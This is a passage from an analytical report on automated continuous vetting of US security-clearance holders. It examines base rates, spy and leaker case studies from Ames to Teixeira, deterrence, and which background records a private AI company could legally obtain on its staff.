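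This evidence has no comparison group either. Plenty of people lose a promotion or a clearance without stealing anything, and the study doesn't show how much a setback raises the risk. But the evidence is a reason for officials to respond carefully to alerts. Jaros and colleagues recommend training those who deliver disciplinary notices in de-escalation and having security staff confirm that dismissed employees have lost their access.

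### What the pilots counted as success

None of the pilots tested whether flagged people were more likely to spy. Their developers judged them mainly by whether adjudicators found the information new and useful and acted on it. Those are sensible measures for designing an alert system, but they can't establish predictive validity.

The measure is also circular. The federal guidelines list unpaid debts as a security concern, so the developers wrote rules to find unpaid debts. Adjudicators, who apply the same guidelines, then agreed that many of the debts were relevant. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that debtors are more likely than other people to spy.

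A 2012 pilot on about 2,500 contractors was meant to show, among other things, that continuous evaluation could detect insider threats, but the ACES history doesn't report whether it did.

None of the pilot summaries in the history reports a confirmed spy or leaker, though the one on the Army's internal investigations gives no detailed results. GAO's counts for the Mirador pilot have no category for spying or leaking.

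The government may know more than it has published. Herbig and colleagues list two restricted PERSEREC studies on counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. In 2004 Timm, Buck and Chandler reported on information from ACES checks that interested counterintelligence units. In 2007 Chandler and Jung evaluated how well the ACES rules identified counterintelligence issues. Neither title mentions a confirmed spy, and a lead can easily have an innocent explanation.

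Spying is so rare that the lack of a confirmed case isn't evidence that the checks fail. The main ACES pilots checked roughly 39,000 people between investigations. If two of every million clearance holders turned to spying or leaking each year, a group that size would have fewer than one new case per decade on average. The Mirador pilot had covered between 425,000 and 635,000 person-years by February 2017, enough to expect about one case at the same rate. Even if the checks flagged half of all cases, the Mirador pilot would have a roughly 60 percent chance of finding none.

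Spying is too rare to be a practical test of the program. At two cases a year among a million people, a decade would produce only 20. Researchers could instead follow flagged and unflagged people for a few years and compare how often each group mishandled classified documents or tried to open files they had no reason to see. These violations are far more common than espionage, so any difference between the groups would show up sooner.

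The substitute would have to be chosen carefully, however. In the exfiltration study, 27 of the 83 people had inappropriately tried to see protected information outside their need to know, but only four had a record of careless security habits that continued after a manager spoke to them. A check that predicted carelessness might therefore miss most spies.

In 2017 GAO warned that ODNI could not be sure continuous evaluation was effectively identifying risks to national security, and the three performance measures ODNI later adopted don't show whether it was. In an overview of its work, PERSEREC (2020) lists recent studies on how often to run the checks, how reliable the data are and which other sources might fill gaps. Those studies can help the system find records, but they don't address whether people with records are more likely to spy.

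### One spy in 45,200 alerts

Even if the checks had good predictive validity, almost every alert would concern someone who is not a spy, because spying and leaking are rare among people with clearances. The Federation of American Scientists described the fraction of spies, terrorists and leakers among employees as "minuscule".

At the recent rate of 1.13 actionable alerts per 100 people per quarter, one million enrolled people would generate 11,300 alerts a quarter, or 45,200 a year. If two of the million turn to spying or leaking each year, and the checks flag one of them with a single alert, then one alert in 45,200 would concern a spy or leaker.

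The assumed rate of two per million a year is fairly high. Herbig counted 67 offenders who began between 1990 and 2015, or about 2.6 a year, and some of them had no clearance. Roughly 4.2 million people were eligible for clearances in 2015, so the known rate is at most about 0.6 per million a year. The true rate is higher if some spies and leakers escaped detection or prosecution, and the example allows for more than two unknown offenders for every known one.

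The link between flags and spying in the example is also much stronger than anyone has demonstrated. The checks flag half of the spies, while the other 999,998 people set off fewer than five alerts per 100 people a year, so flags are at least 11 times as common among spies.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Alerts a year | Spies or leakers flagged a year | Alerts for each one |
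|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 45,200 | 1 | 45,200 |
| The checks flag every spy | 45,200 | 2 | 22,600 |
| Twenty people turn each year, and the checks flag half | 45,200 | 10 | 4,520 |
| The system produces alerts at the Mirador pilot's higher estimated rate | 4,900 | 1 | 4,900 |
| Spies set off alerts no more often than anyone else | 45,200 | 0.09 | 500,000 |

Even if the system flagged every spy, the odds that an alert pointed to one would only double. The number of spies and the number of alerts affect those odds more, and an agency can control only the number of alerts. It could raise its thresholds until the system produced a tenth as many, but it might then miss the spy, and probably would if the spy, like most people with alerts, had a modest debt.

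Looking only at the most serious alerts might help. If 4.7 percent of alerts ended in a revocation, condition or warning, as in the Mirador pilot's finished cases, there would be about 2,100 such decisions a year. In the best case, one of those decisions would involve the spy, and the other 2,099 people would have lost a clearance or been restricted or warned though they were never going to spy.

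An alert is therefore very weak evidence that any particular person is spying or leaking. Pratt's lien gives the Navy good reason to ask about the taxes but almost no reason to suspect espionage.

### Reliability and vulnerability to recruitment

Supporters of the checks can fairly reply that whether flagged problems predict spying or leaking is the wrong test. Adjudicators decide whether a person is reliable enough to hold a clearance, and finding spies is only part of that. An employee with a serious drug problem might lose classified papers, ignore security rules or become violent. Luckey and colleagues define insider threats to include accidental harm, and they recommend that the government's definition also cover physical attacks.

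The pilots' outcome measure makes more sense for this purpose, because adjudicators were answering the same question they answer in any clearance decision. An employer might reasonably want to know about the large tax debts and felony arrests in the beta test even if they don't predict spying. But the pilots didn't follow these people to see whether they later caused more accidents or security breaches than others.

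One argument for the checks is that a person in debt is an easier target for recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. PERSEREC's work in the 1990s included guidance on how such services look for people in financial distress. A check could reveal the debt before such a service found it, so that the employer could help the person or limit their access.

Recruitment by foreign services accounts for a minority of cases, though. Most of the 67 people in Herbig's most recent group volunteered, and 40 percent were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60 percent of those recruits, or about 16 people, and family or friends recruited the rest. In the exfiltration study, volunteers outnumbered recruits 47 to 24.

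Blackmail is rarer still. Herbig found nobody since 1980 whose main motive was coercion, and Jaros and colleagues found real or perceived blackmail in five of their 83 cases. If debt makes people vulnerable, it probably does so mostly by making offers of money more attractive.

### Early help

The most appealing defense of the checks is that they could lead to help before a problem becomes a crisis. According to Herbig, in many espionage cases a personal problem builds over some months before a further event pushes the person to act. Someone going through an expensive divorce might cope until one more lawyer's bill arrives. An alert while the problem is building would give an employer time to step in.

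PERSEREC describes warning signs as "opportunities for intervention" as well as signals of possible threats. Jaros and colleagues similarly hope to bring people back into the productive workforce. Only nine of their 83 subjects had sought a particular job to steal, so for most of the others there was probably a time when help might have worked.

Offering help in response to alerts also makes the low base rate of spying much less of a problem. If an employer offers debt counseling to 45,200 people and only one of them would have become a spy, the other 45,199 have still received something useful, and nobody has to be accused of anything. False alarms do much more damage when an alert leads to a suspension than when it leads to a conversation about a payment plan.

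This is plausible, but the pilots didn't test it. Their published summaries count investigations, revocations and other official actions, and none describes a trial of counseling or financial help. An agency could run a simple trial by offering prompt help to a random half of the people with moderate debt alerts, then comparing the two groups' debts and security records two years later. That comparison could show whether the help worked even if no spying was detected in either group.

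### A cheap first sift

Records checks can narrow a large workforce to a smaller group that investigators then examine by other means, so the checks don't have to identify spies by themselves. Luckey and colleagues similarly suggest that continuous evaluation could be less intrusive than the old system, because only the people it flags would receive closer scrutiny.

Continuous evaluation could also be cheaper than periodic reinvestigation. Luckey and colleagues cite an official 2018 estimate of about $5,596 for a Top Secret investigation. If every one of the 45,200 alerts led to an investigation at that price, the total would be about $253 million a year. Reinvestigating a million people every five years would cost about $1.1 billion a year at the same price. Actual reinvestigations may cost less, and most alerts need far less than a full investigation. The RAND team estimated that savings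 might appear after six years.

A first sift can reduce the number of innocent people a second test picks out for each spy it catches. Suppose a review of a person's downloads catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly picks out 1 percent of everyone else. Applied to all one million people, it would pick out about 10,000 innocent people and 1.6 spies a year, or one spy for every 6,250 innocent people. Applied only to the people with alerts, and assuming each alert is a different person, it would pick out 452 innocent people and 0.8 spies, or one spy for every 565.

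Reviewing downloads only for people flagged by the records checks puts far fewer innocent people under suspicion. But the agency misses the spies who weren't flagged, so it catches half as many as it would by reviewing everyone's downloads. An agency with the resources to review everyone's might reasonably prefer to do so.

Other tests could replace the download review. In 2015 IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, invited proposals for "active indicators." The Federation of American Scientists reported that these would introduce something into a person's computer environment that a spy would react to differently from other people. For example, a hint that certain file searches might attract notice would mean little to most employees, but a spy might abruptly stop searching.

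Coworkers could also help with the initial screening. In 32 of the 83 exfiltration cases, someone noticed worrying behavior before the arrest, and in 23 of these someone reported it. Twenty-one people had told someone other than an accomplice or handler what they were doing, the same number as had any financial problem covered by the guidelines. Luckey and colleagues recommend a central channel for reports from relatives, neighbors and colleagues. Such reports also produce false alarms, however, and the study has no figures on how often people notice worrying behavior in loyal colleagues.

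The first-sift argument also depends on the first premise. In the two-test example, the number of innocent people for each spy falls from 6,250 to 565 only because flags are 11 times as common among spies. If spies have debts and arrests at the same rate as their colleagues, the ratio stays at 6,250, as it would if the agency had picked the 45,200 people at random.

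## Known spies and leakers: what records checks would have shown, and whether checks deter

Individual cases can sometimes show what was on file about a person before they first gave away a secret, which group statistics can't. Each of the nine people below spied, leaked or stands accused of it. The questions in each case are whether a record of the kind the pilots searched existed before the first disclosure, and whether officials would have learned anything new from it.

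On the public evidence, records checks would probably have told investigators something new about John Walker and Aldrich Ames, though only that they had money trouble of a common kind. Local police had refused Jack Teixeira a firearm card, but clearance investigators apparently already knew why. No record that checks would have flagged is public for Chelsea Manning, Reality Winner, Asif Rahman, Nathan Laatsch or Ian Brinksman. For Edward Snowden, only an overseas trip comes close.

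### Ames: debts before the spying, cash after it

Aldrich Ames was a CIA officer who sold the Soviet Union the identities of people spying on it for the United States. He began on April 16, 1985, with a note to the Soviet embassy in Washington asking for $50,000, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994. The fullest public account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), which drew on an inspector general's interviews with more than 300 people.

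Ames was in debt before the Soviets paid him. When he separated from his first wife in 1983, he took on $33,350 in credit card and other bills and agreed to pay her another $12,600 in installments. He told the committee's chairman that money worries led him to start thinking about espionage between December 1984 and February 1985, although he also called his position "not a truly desperate situation."

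A credit check that winter would probably have shown some of this. It might not have produced a flag, because a typical debt rule is triggered by missed payments and the committee doesn't report that Ames missed any. An adjudicator would also have seen a divorce, which the clearance guidelines list as a circumstance that can excuse financial trouble.

The famous records are three later reports of large cash transactions, held in Treasury files: a $13,000 deposit in 1985, a $15,000 deposit in 1986, and a conversion of Italian lira into $22,107 after Ames returned from a posting in Rome in 1989. The deposits were almost certainly payments for spying. Ames received his first $50,000 on May 17, 1985, and on June 13 he handed over documents identifying more than ten of the most important American sources. Even an instant alert on the first deposit would have come at most 27 days before he handed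 over those documents, though it could still have prevented much of his spying over the next eight years.

The CIA eventually ran the check. In November 1989 a colleague who knew Ames and his wife well reported that he seemed to be living beyond his means, and an investigator asked for the Treasury data. The three reports arrived in January 1990. That month the investigator left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the work. Other leads then took up most of the year.

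The credit check that the investigator ordered on Ames in September showed nothing unusual, presumably because money from spying had paid off his debts, the only problem a credit bureau would have noticed. By then he had paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000.

In a reinvestigation in the spring of 1991, several of Ames's coworkers described spending that a government salary couldn't explain. One said it wouldn't be a surprise if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took the remark back. The security officer who assessed the file concluded that it had no counterintelligence implications, and Ames kept his clearance. More frequent queries would not have shortened the four years between the Treasury's answer and the arrest, because the CIA already had the records.

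The same investigator had spent much of 1988 and 1989 on another CIA employee whose spending also exceeded their salary. The extra money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance. The inquiry took a year and diverted the only investigator assigned to the lost Soviet sources. At the end of it, the agency took an apparently innocent employee off sensitive operations. This second case is evidence against treating Ames as proof that unexplained money exposes spies.

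His colleagues knew far more about him than any database recorded. One of his supervisors in Rome recalled him being drunk about three times a week, and another reportedly called him "one of the worst drunks in the outfit." The security officer there raised his drinking and spending with the senior CIA officer in the city. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, none of it went into his personnel or security file.

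### Walker: what a former wife knew

John Walker, a Navy warrant officer with access to codes, started selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1967. According to The Week (2014), he was close to bankruptcy at the time, and his friends knew about his erratic behavior but the Navy did not. A modern credit check might well have revealed debts the Navy didn't know about. Of the nine cases, this one best supports the use of records checks, although it doesn't show how many other sailors owed as much and stayed loyal.

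Walker left the Navy in 1976. Herbig and colleagues use the case to illustrate the danger of relying on reinvestigations on a fixed schedule, since he quit to avoid another one that was due. According to the biography they quote, he was afraid of what his former wife, Barbara, who knew about the spying, would tell an investigator.

An automated query doesn't interview former wives. The part of the reinvestigation that frightened Walker was the part that continuous evaluation leaves out.

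After his departure, Walker kept selling material he got from friends and relatives who still had access, including Jerry Whitworth, a Navy friend. According to *SPY TIP FOLLOWED TAROT CARDS*, a 1985 press report, the Pentagon said that Whitworth had twice been reapproved for Top Secret during the alleged spying. Walker's former wife, Barbara, finally turned him in, and the FBI arrested him in 1985. *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (USNI News, 2014) reports that Walker believed he might have continued if not for her.

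### Manning, Snowden and Winner

These three leaked before the Defense Department had enrolled most of its workforce, and money played no known part in what they did.

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, began sending classified files to WikiLeaks in early 2010. Testimony in the military case showed that supervisors had already seen worrying behavior, such as Manning overturning a table during a counseling session in December 2009. A sergeant wrote memorandums about Manning's emotional state, yet Manning kept access to classified systems until May 2010. The Army had this information in time but didn't act on it, and checks of credit and court records would not have found it.

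Edward Snowden copied National Security Agency files while working for contractors in Hawaii and gave them to journalists in 2013. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that he began mass downloading about two weeks after managers reprimanded him over a workplace dispute. Managers knew about the reprimand, but it was a weak warning sign because reprimands are common and very few are followed by a security breach.

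Snowden is also the only one of the three with a possible travel record. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2013 that an official review found that a 2011 background investigation hadn't thoroughly pursued an apparent trip to India that Snowden had failed to report. The investigators evidently knew about the trip, so an alert from a travel database would have repeated what they already had. As the Federation of American Scientists noted, Ames and Snowden seem to share few traits, which makes it hard to write one set of rules that would catch both.

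Reality Winner, a former Air Force linguist, started work for an NSA contractor in Georgia in February 2017. In May she printed a report on Russian interference in the 2016 election and mailed it to a news outlet. She had criticized the president on social media, as had millions of other people. The FBI's affidavit describes a quick investigation that relied on workplace computers. Six people had printed the report, and only Winner's desk computer showed email contact with the outlet. It is not publicly known whether she was in the Defense Department's pilot.

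### Teixeira: four incidents and three silent supervisors

Jack Teixeira is a better test because he leaked after the checks had become universal in the Defense Department. He was an Air National Guardsman who maintained computer networks at a Massachusetts base. He posted classified intelligence to a chat group on Discord, a social media platform, and later pleaded guilty.

The Department of Defense's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* reports that all of the department's roughly 3.6 million clearance holders were enrolled in continuous vetting by October 2021. Teixeira received his clearance that June, so he was almost certainly among them. It is not public whether the system ever raised an alert about him. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a senior official told reporters that the Pentagon's 45-day review after the leak didn't examine the specifics of his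 case.

Records about Teixeira existed beforehand. In 2018 his high school suspended him after a classmate overheard remarks about guns, Molotov cocktails and racial threats. Local police then refused him a firearm identification card that year and again in 2019. *Accused Pentagon leaker's violent rhetoric raises fresh questions*, by Bertrand, Lyngaas and colleagues, describes court papers that include a later application in which Teixeira wrote that clearance investigators knew of the incident and had the police reports.

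If that was true, an automated alert about the refusals would not have counted as previously unknown information. The checks might not have produced an alert at all, since a refused permit is neither an arrest nor a conviction, and the record of it may never leave the local police department.

The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) confirms that Jack Teixeira's background check found some negative information and that adjudicators granted his clearance anyway. They didn't pass the details to his unit because agencies didn't routinely share them. The inspector general thought the unit might have acted faster on later warning signs if it had known.

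There were several later signs:

- In July or August 2022, someone saw Teixeira viewing intelligence on Top Secret sites and told his supervisor, who didn't write it down.
- On September 15, a unit member caught him making notes from intelligence reports. Superiors told him to shred the note, but nobody checked whether he had or what it contained.
- On October 25, he asked very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer others with information he had no reason to know. Leaders ordered him to stop his "deep dives."
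- On January 30, 2023, a colleague saw him viewing intelligence again. Squadron leaders gave security officials a heavily watered-down account.

Three people knew they had a duty to report these incidents but deliberately didn't report them in full. The Air Force Inspector General found that a proper report could have ended the leaking several months earlier.

It could not have prevented the leak, though. The FBI believes that Teixeira started posting classified information as early as February 2022, at least five months before the first incident on the list, so his colleagues saw an offense already in progress. The only known warning before February 2022 was his school suspension and its consequences, which adjudicators had apparently weighed and accepted.

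It is less clear whether checks would have found Teixeira's online posts. He wrote on Discord about wanting to kill large numbers of people, but in private groups that the government doesn't search. Charlie Sowell, a former official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, told Raw Story in *How the government's social media screening fails to flag extremists from within* (2023) that "a really good continuous vetting system" would have picked something up. The actual system didn't include social media. Mark Frownfelter, an official at the same office, said agencies had described manual searches of public posts as a "high-volume effort for a low yield of return."

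### Rahman, Laatsch and Brinksman

Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst since 2016, pleaded guilty in January 2025 to leaking Top Secret documents, including two about Israeli plans to strike Iran. According to court papers, the offenses began in the spring of 2024. By then agencies were supposed to have enrolled all their clearance holders in continuous vetting, but the CIA publishes nothing about its program. Whether Rahman was enrolled, and whether the checks produced any alerts about him, is not public.

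In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a civilian computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division, on a charge of trying to pass classified information to a friendly foreign government. As a Defense employee with a clearance, he was almost certainly enrolled in automated records checks. It is not publicly known whether they produced an alert. The FBI said it had acted on a tip that someone had offered the information, and that the person had expressed disagreement with the administration's values in the offer.

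Ian Brinksman is the most recent of the nine. The FBI arrested him on October 23, 2026, on a charge of unlawfully transmitting national defense information. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026), the person he allegedly leaked to repeatedly posted classified information to an online publication. *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (Trotta, 2026) reports that prosecutors describe her as a romantic partner, and that Brinksman worked for the government before working for a contractor. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) identifies the agency as the CIA.

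Brinksman held a Top Secret clearance. Whether he was enrolled in continuous evaluation, and whether it produced any alerts about him, is not public. No court has tested the allegations against him, but if they are accurate, the warning sign was that he opened intelligence reports "far outside his own duties." Teixeira's colleagues saw him do the same. Detecting such behavior is a job for network monitoring rather than records checks.

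### The nine cases side by side

| Person | Searchable record before the first disclosure | New to officials? | Enrolled in automated checks? | Alert raised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Probably: heavy debts | Probably | No such program | – |
| Ames | Probably: debts from a divorce | Probably | No such program | – |
| Teixeira | Possibly: refused a firearm card | Apparently not | Almost certainly | Not public |
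| Snowden | Possibly: an unreported trip | No | Program not yet running | – |
| Manning | None public | – | Program not yet running | – |
| Winner | None public | – | Not public | Not public |
| Rahman | None public | – | Not public | Not public |
| Laatsch | None public | – | Almost certainly | Not public |
| Brinksman | None public | – | Not public | Not public |

Walker, Ames and arguably Teixeira had a searchable record beforehand. Manning and Snowden had shown warning signs that their supervisors knew about but that probably weren't in any database. Ames could also go in this second group, since people at the CIA knew about his drinking for more than a decade before he approached the Soviets. As far as is publicly known, Winner, Rahman, Laatsch and Brinksman had neither kind of warning.

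Charging documents describe an offense, and prosecutors needn't mention a late credit card payment unless it helps prove a motive. Rahman or Laatsch could have had a debt alert that no one outside the government has heard about. But when investigators go through someone's past after an arrest, they find oddities that would have meant little before it.

### Cases that never become cases

The table lists these nine people because they are well known. They are not a representative sample of any group, and adding or removing two of them would change the proportions in the table.

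A deeper problem affects the cases after 2021. If the checks work, they remove people with bad records before those people do any harm, so the ones who go on to leak will tend to have clean records. Suppose 20 clearance holders would otherwise turn to spying, and ten of them have a serious debt. If the checks stop eight of those ten, the other 12 go ahead, and only two of them have a debt. Someone studying the 12 would conclude that debt was a factor in one case in six, when the true figure was one in two. One would therefore expect recent leakers to have clean records whether the system works very well or not at all.

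The public record contains almost nothing about people whom the checks stop early. According to the Department of Defense, the clearance holder arrested in 2021 after an alert about an attempted-murder warrant also lost access. There is no reason to think this person would have become a spy. Many people have lost a clearance over an alert, and nobody can know whether any of them would have become one.

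The exception is someone who turns to spying after being removed. The CIA hired Edward Lee Howard in 1981 and briefed him on its Moscow operations to prepare him for a posting there. In 1983 he made damaging admissions during a polygraph test, and the agency abruptly fired him. Howard grew bitter, decided late in 1984 to take revenge, and is believed to have met the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in January 1985. The vetting worked as intended and found a serious problem before any betrayal, but the firing may have led him to spy. Because Howard is in the history books for what he did afterwards, they leave out people who were fired in the same way and never spied.

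### Can a check discourage what it doesn't catch?

Deterrence, unlike detection, means that people refrain from misconduct because they expect to be caught and face consequences. The software detects a problem if it finds Pratt's tax lien. It deters one if Pratt pays the taxes on time for fear that the Navy would hear about a lien, but no alert will show that.

In 1999, PERSEREC argued for checking records at irregular times, partly as a deterrent. Herbig and colleagues wrote that such checks could discourage misconduct because people "would not know exactly when their records would be checked."

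After the Ames case, a 1995 executive order required employees with access to especially sensitive information to file annual financial disclosures, partly to deter crimes committed for profit. The Federation of American Scientists describes the wider insider threat program as intended to "deter and detect" espionage and leaks.

The original argument fits the present system less well, because continuous vetting runs all the time and so depends little on surprise. Any deterrent effect now has to come from people assuming that their employer will almost certainly learn of an arrest or a large unpaid debt.

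Checks can deter misconduct only if a person knows about them, believes they would reveal it, and fears the consequences more than they want what the misconduct would bring. Clearance holders can reasonably expect records checks to reveal debts and drunk driving, but not the copying of a file. The checks could deter a paid spy who worried about explaining the money, but someone like Manning or Winner, who took no money, would have little to worry about.

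The third condition has opposing effects, since harsh consequences should deter more misconduct but also discourage people from coming forward. Heather Green, a DCSA official, encouraged clearance holders to report their own financial trouble and said that those who did would most likely get some kind of help. In Teixeira's unit, members held back details because they feared that security officials might "overreact." A system known for severity could lose the reports from colleagues that were the best source of information in several of these cases.

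A few cases suggest how people respond to the fear of discovery. Walker gave up his own access and carried on through others. Teixeira reportedly worried about being seen copying material at work, and changed his method instead of stopping. Passing a check may also reassure someone who is already spying. Ames said that passing a polygraph in 1986 had given him confidence, and he went into the 1991 reinvestigation expecting pointed questions about his money, but nobody asked them.

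None of this shows that checks fail to deter. All three men were already spying or leaking, so whatever fear they felt at the beginning had not stopped them. The record omits people whom the prospect of a check deterred for good and people whom checks stopped early.

### What evidence would show deterrence

To test whether checks deter misconduct, researchers need an outcome they can measure in the same way for people who are being checked and people who aren't, such as tax liens or arrests collected from public records for both groups. The number of alerts is not a suitable measure because enrolling people makes officials aware of more misconduct, so the count goes up even if actual misconduct goes down.

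The Defense Department had a good opportunity to test whether checks deter, because it enrolled people in stages between 2014 and 2021. It could have chosen at random who went first and told them they were enrolled. Suppose that 1 percent of clearance holders get a tax lien or an arrest in a normal year, and that knowing about the checks lowers this to 0.9 percent. Researchers would need about 150,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference within a year. The pilot was large enough for that by the end of 2015, and far more people had not yet been enrolled.

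The published results include no such comparison. The 1999 claim is reasonable, but more than 25 years later there is no public evidence for or against it.

Everyone with a Defense clearance is now enrolled, so there is no unchecked group for comparison. The department could still test whether awareness of the checks affects behavior. It could send a random half of its clearance holders a yearly letter explaining which records it checks and what help is available, then compare new tax debts in the two halves.

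Spying itself is too rare for this design to measure. Even if the checks deterred half the people who would otherwise become spies, assumed to be two per million each year, researchers would need more than 23 million people in each group to detect the effect in a year. That is several times the number enrolled.

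## Which records a private AI company can obtain

A private employer in the United States can buy credit reports, court records and property records on employees who consent. Even with consent, it can't get most of the government files that the pilots also searched, such as FBI criminal histories, banks' reports to the Treasury and border-crossing records. A company could use eight of the 33 sources in the 2007 inventory for ACES, the pilots' research system.

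Congress has opened FBI files to a few private industries, including nuclear power and banking, but not to AI developers. In June 2026 the president told security agencies to offer willing AI companies help with vetting. The agencies don't appear to have published any terms.

### Where the government's access comes from

The Defense Department could search so widely because clearance holders had signed a release and executive orders and statutes gave the department its own authority. Executive Order 12968, from 1995, allows the government to investigate people with access to classified information "at any time during the period of access," as DHS noted in its assessment of ACES. Executive Order 13467, from 2008, defines continuous evaluation to include checks of commercial databases, government databases and other information "lawfully available to security officials."

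Because of that last phrase, an agency can search a database under the order only if some other law or agreement already allows it. In its 2014 Federal Register notice, the department therefore promised to respect each source's permitted uses. It also ruled out automated checks of health and medical records.

PERSEREC, which built ACES, therefore had to negotiate for data. Herbig and colleagues write that in 1995 PERSEREC brokered an agreement between the Treasury and the Defense Department to share reports of large cash transactions. The agreements for ACES at first covered only military personnel, Defense employees and Defense contractors. Most later expanded to cover anyone who needed a clearance, a suitability check for a government job, or access to a government network or building. None of these categories includes an engineer who protects a company's own secrets.

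The main statute on police records is 5 U.S.C. § 9101, *Access to criminal history records for national security and other purposes*. It requires courts and police agencies at every level of government to give their criminal history records to a "covered agency" that asks for them. Covered agencies include the Defense and State Departments, the CIA, the FBI and other federal bodies with authority to run background investigations. A private contractor counts only while it investigates on behalf of one of them.

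The agency must also have a listed purpose, such as deciding on access to classified information, military service or a position of public trust. Section 9101 overrides state privacy laws. Since 2015 it has also covered sealed records that state or local police can see for background checks.

Section 11001, also in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, made the previously optional checks mandatory for federal agencies. Agencies must run automated checks on each covered person at least twice every five years, at random or irregular times unless they check more often. They may draw on government files, commercial data, credit bureaus and social media.

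### Why an employee's consent is not enough

Under section 9101, an agency needs a person's written consent before it can ask for their police records. An AI company could get that consent by having an engineer sign the same release that Pratt signed for the Navy, but it still wouldn't be a covered agency or have a purpose the section lists. A police department would therefore have no duty under section 9101 to answer the company's request.

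Consent doesn't help the company obtain suspicious activity reports either, but for a different reason. The Bank Secrecy Act forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed one, so the engineer can't authorize anyone else to read it. A bank employee who reveals a report risks prosecution.

Border-crossing records fall under the Privacy Act of 1974, which lets a federal agency release a person's file with that person's written consent. But the act doesn't require the agency to run a checking service for employers.

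People can authorize an employer to see some records, including their credit reports, tax accounts and records of past military service. Their consent is not enough if the law reserves a record for certain recipients.

### Record by record

| Record | Can a private employer get it? | Main law | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI criminal history | Not for ordinary jobs | 28 U.S.C. 534 and Public Law 92-544 | Court searches |
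| State criminal history | In some states | State law | Court searches |
| Ongoing arrest notices (Rap Back) | Not without legal authority for the fingerprint check | Same as for FBI files | Commercial monitoring of jail bookings |
| Suspicious activity reports | No | Bank Secrecy Act, 31 U.S.C. 5318(g) | None |
| Large cash transaction reports | No | Bank Secrecy Act, 31 U.S.C. 5313 and 5319 | Financial disclosure form |
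| Tax debts | Yes, with a signed form | 26 U.S.C. 6103 | Public lien notices |
| Foreign travel | No routine access | Privacy Act, 5 U.S.C. 552a | Rule that staff report trips |
| Military service | Yes, with the veteran's signature | Privacy Act | Discharge certificate |
| Credit reports | Yes, with written permission | Fair Credit Reporting Act, 15 U.S.C. 1681b | Not needed |
| Court and jail records | Mostly | State law and court rules | Not needed |
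| Real estate, vehicles, boats, aircraft | Mostly | Driver's Privacy Protection Act for vehicles | Not needed |
| Sanctions lists | Yes | Public | Not needed |
| Public social media | Yes | Fair Credit Reporting Act if a vendor compiles a report | Not needed |

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies when a company buys court or property records from a background-check firm. State laws further limit what a company may do with any of these records.

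#### Criminal history and arrest notices

The FBI shares its files for employment checks only where a statute allows it. Public Law 92-544, a 1972 law, lets a state authorize checks for a particular occupation, but the results go to a government agency, not the employer. The U.S. Code's *National Crime Prevention and Privacy Compact* organizes the electronic system for exchanging these records for purposes other than criminal justice. Users still need separate legal authority.

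One exception covers private security guards. A 2004 law lets their employers request FBI checks through participating states, with the guard's written consent. The state then tells the employer whether the guard has certain convictions or pending felony charges. An AI company might therefore be able to get these checks on its data center guards but not on the engineers who can copy its models.

States differ in who can obtain their police files. Florida sells criminal histories to the public, and Washington State provides conviction records. California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, restricts its files to people and agencies that a statute authorizes. Californians can order their own state record, but an employer who asks to see it commits a misdemeanor.

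Court records contain much of the same information, since most serious charges end up in court, but they are harder to match to a person. In 2021 a California appeals court ruled that courts may not let the public search their electronic criminal indexes by date of birth or driver's license number. A company may therefore need to obtain the case file to rule out someone else with the same name.

As with the FBI's files, an organization can subscribe to Rap Back only for people whose fingerprints it has legal authority to submit. The Performance Accountability Council scheduled enrollment of contractor employees to begin in March 2026, but that covers people the government already vets.

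Commercial services that monitor jail bookings are the closest substitute. They cover only jails that publish or sell their data, and they match people by name and other personal details instead of fingerprints, so they will miss some arrests and attribute others to the wrong person.

#### Bank reports and tax debts

Private employers have no access to Treasury's file of large cash transactions. A customer generally knows when a bank reports a cash deposit of more than $10,000, because the bank has to ask for identification. A company could therefore ask employees about such deposits on an annual financial disclosure form, as the government does for some especially sensitive positions. Aldrich Ames would presumably have lied on the form, and a private employer couldn't have checked his answers against the three Treasury reports on his cash.

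A private company can obtain records of a person's tax debts with that person's permission. Section 6103 of the tax code makes returns and account information confidential, but a taxpayer can use IRS Form 8821 to let any person or company receive them. The form can also cover the next few tax years.

Public lien notices are a weaker source. The credit bureaus had removed all tax liens from their reports by April 2018. If Pratt worked for an AI company today and received the same $38,000 lien, a credit report wouldn't show it, though a search of public filings should. The IRS also doesn't usually file a notice for debts below $10,000, so many smaller tax debts never appear in public filings.

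#### Foreign travel

In PERSEREC's first database study, investigators found Customs records useful when they could follow up in an interview. The records also helped verify trips that people had reported themselves. A company can require staff to declare foreign trips, and it knows about travel it has paid for, but it can't check private trips against border records. Foreign employees on temporary visas can look up their own arrivals and departures on a government website and show them to an employer. US citizens generally have to request their records.

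Companies that handle military technology already ask about travel. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes an export rule that permits certain transfers to foreign employees if the employer screens them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, including regular travel there and continuing business ties. It recommends a similar review for AI company staff who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous capabilities, and stricter checks for the few who could move a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

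#### Military records

A veteran can authorize the government's records center to release their service file. They can also give an employer the full version of their discharge certificate, which states the reason for leaving and the character of their service. An employer who asked for this certificate could have found the unreported discharges for unsuitability in PERSEREC's first database study. For most veterans, the service record no longer changes, so a company needs to check it only once. No comparable service supplies military pay or drug-test files to employers.

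#### Credit reports and social media

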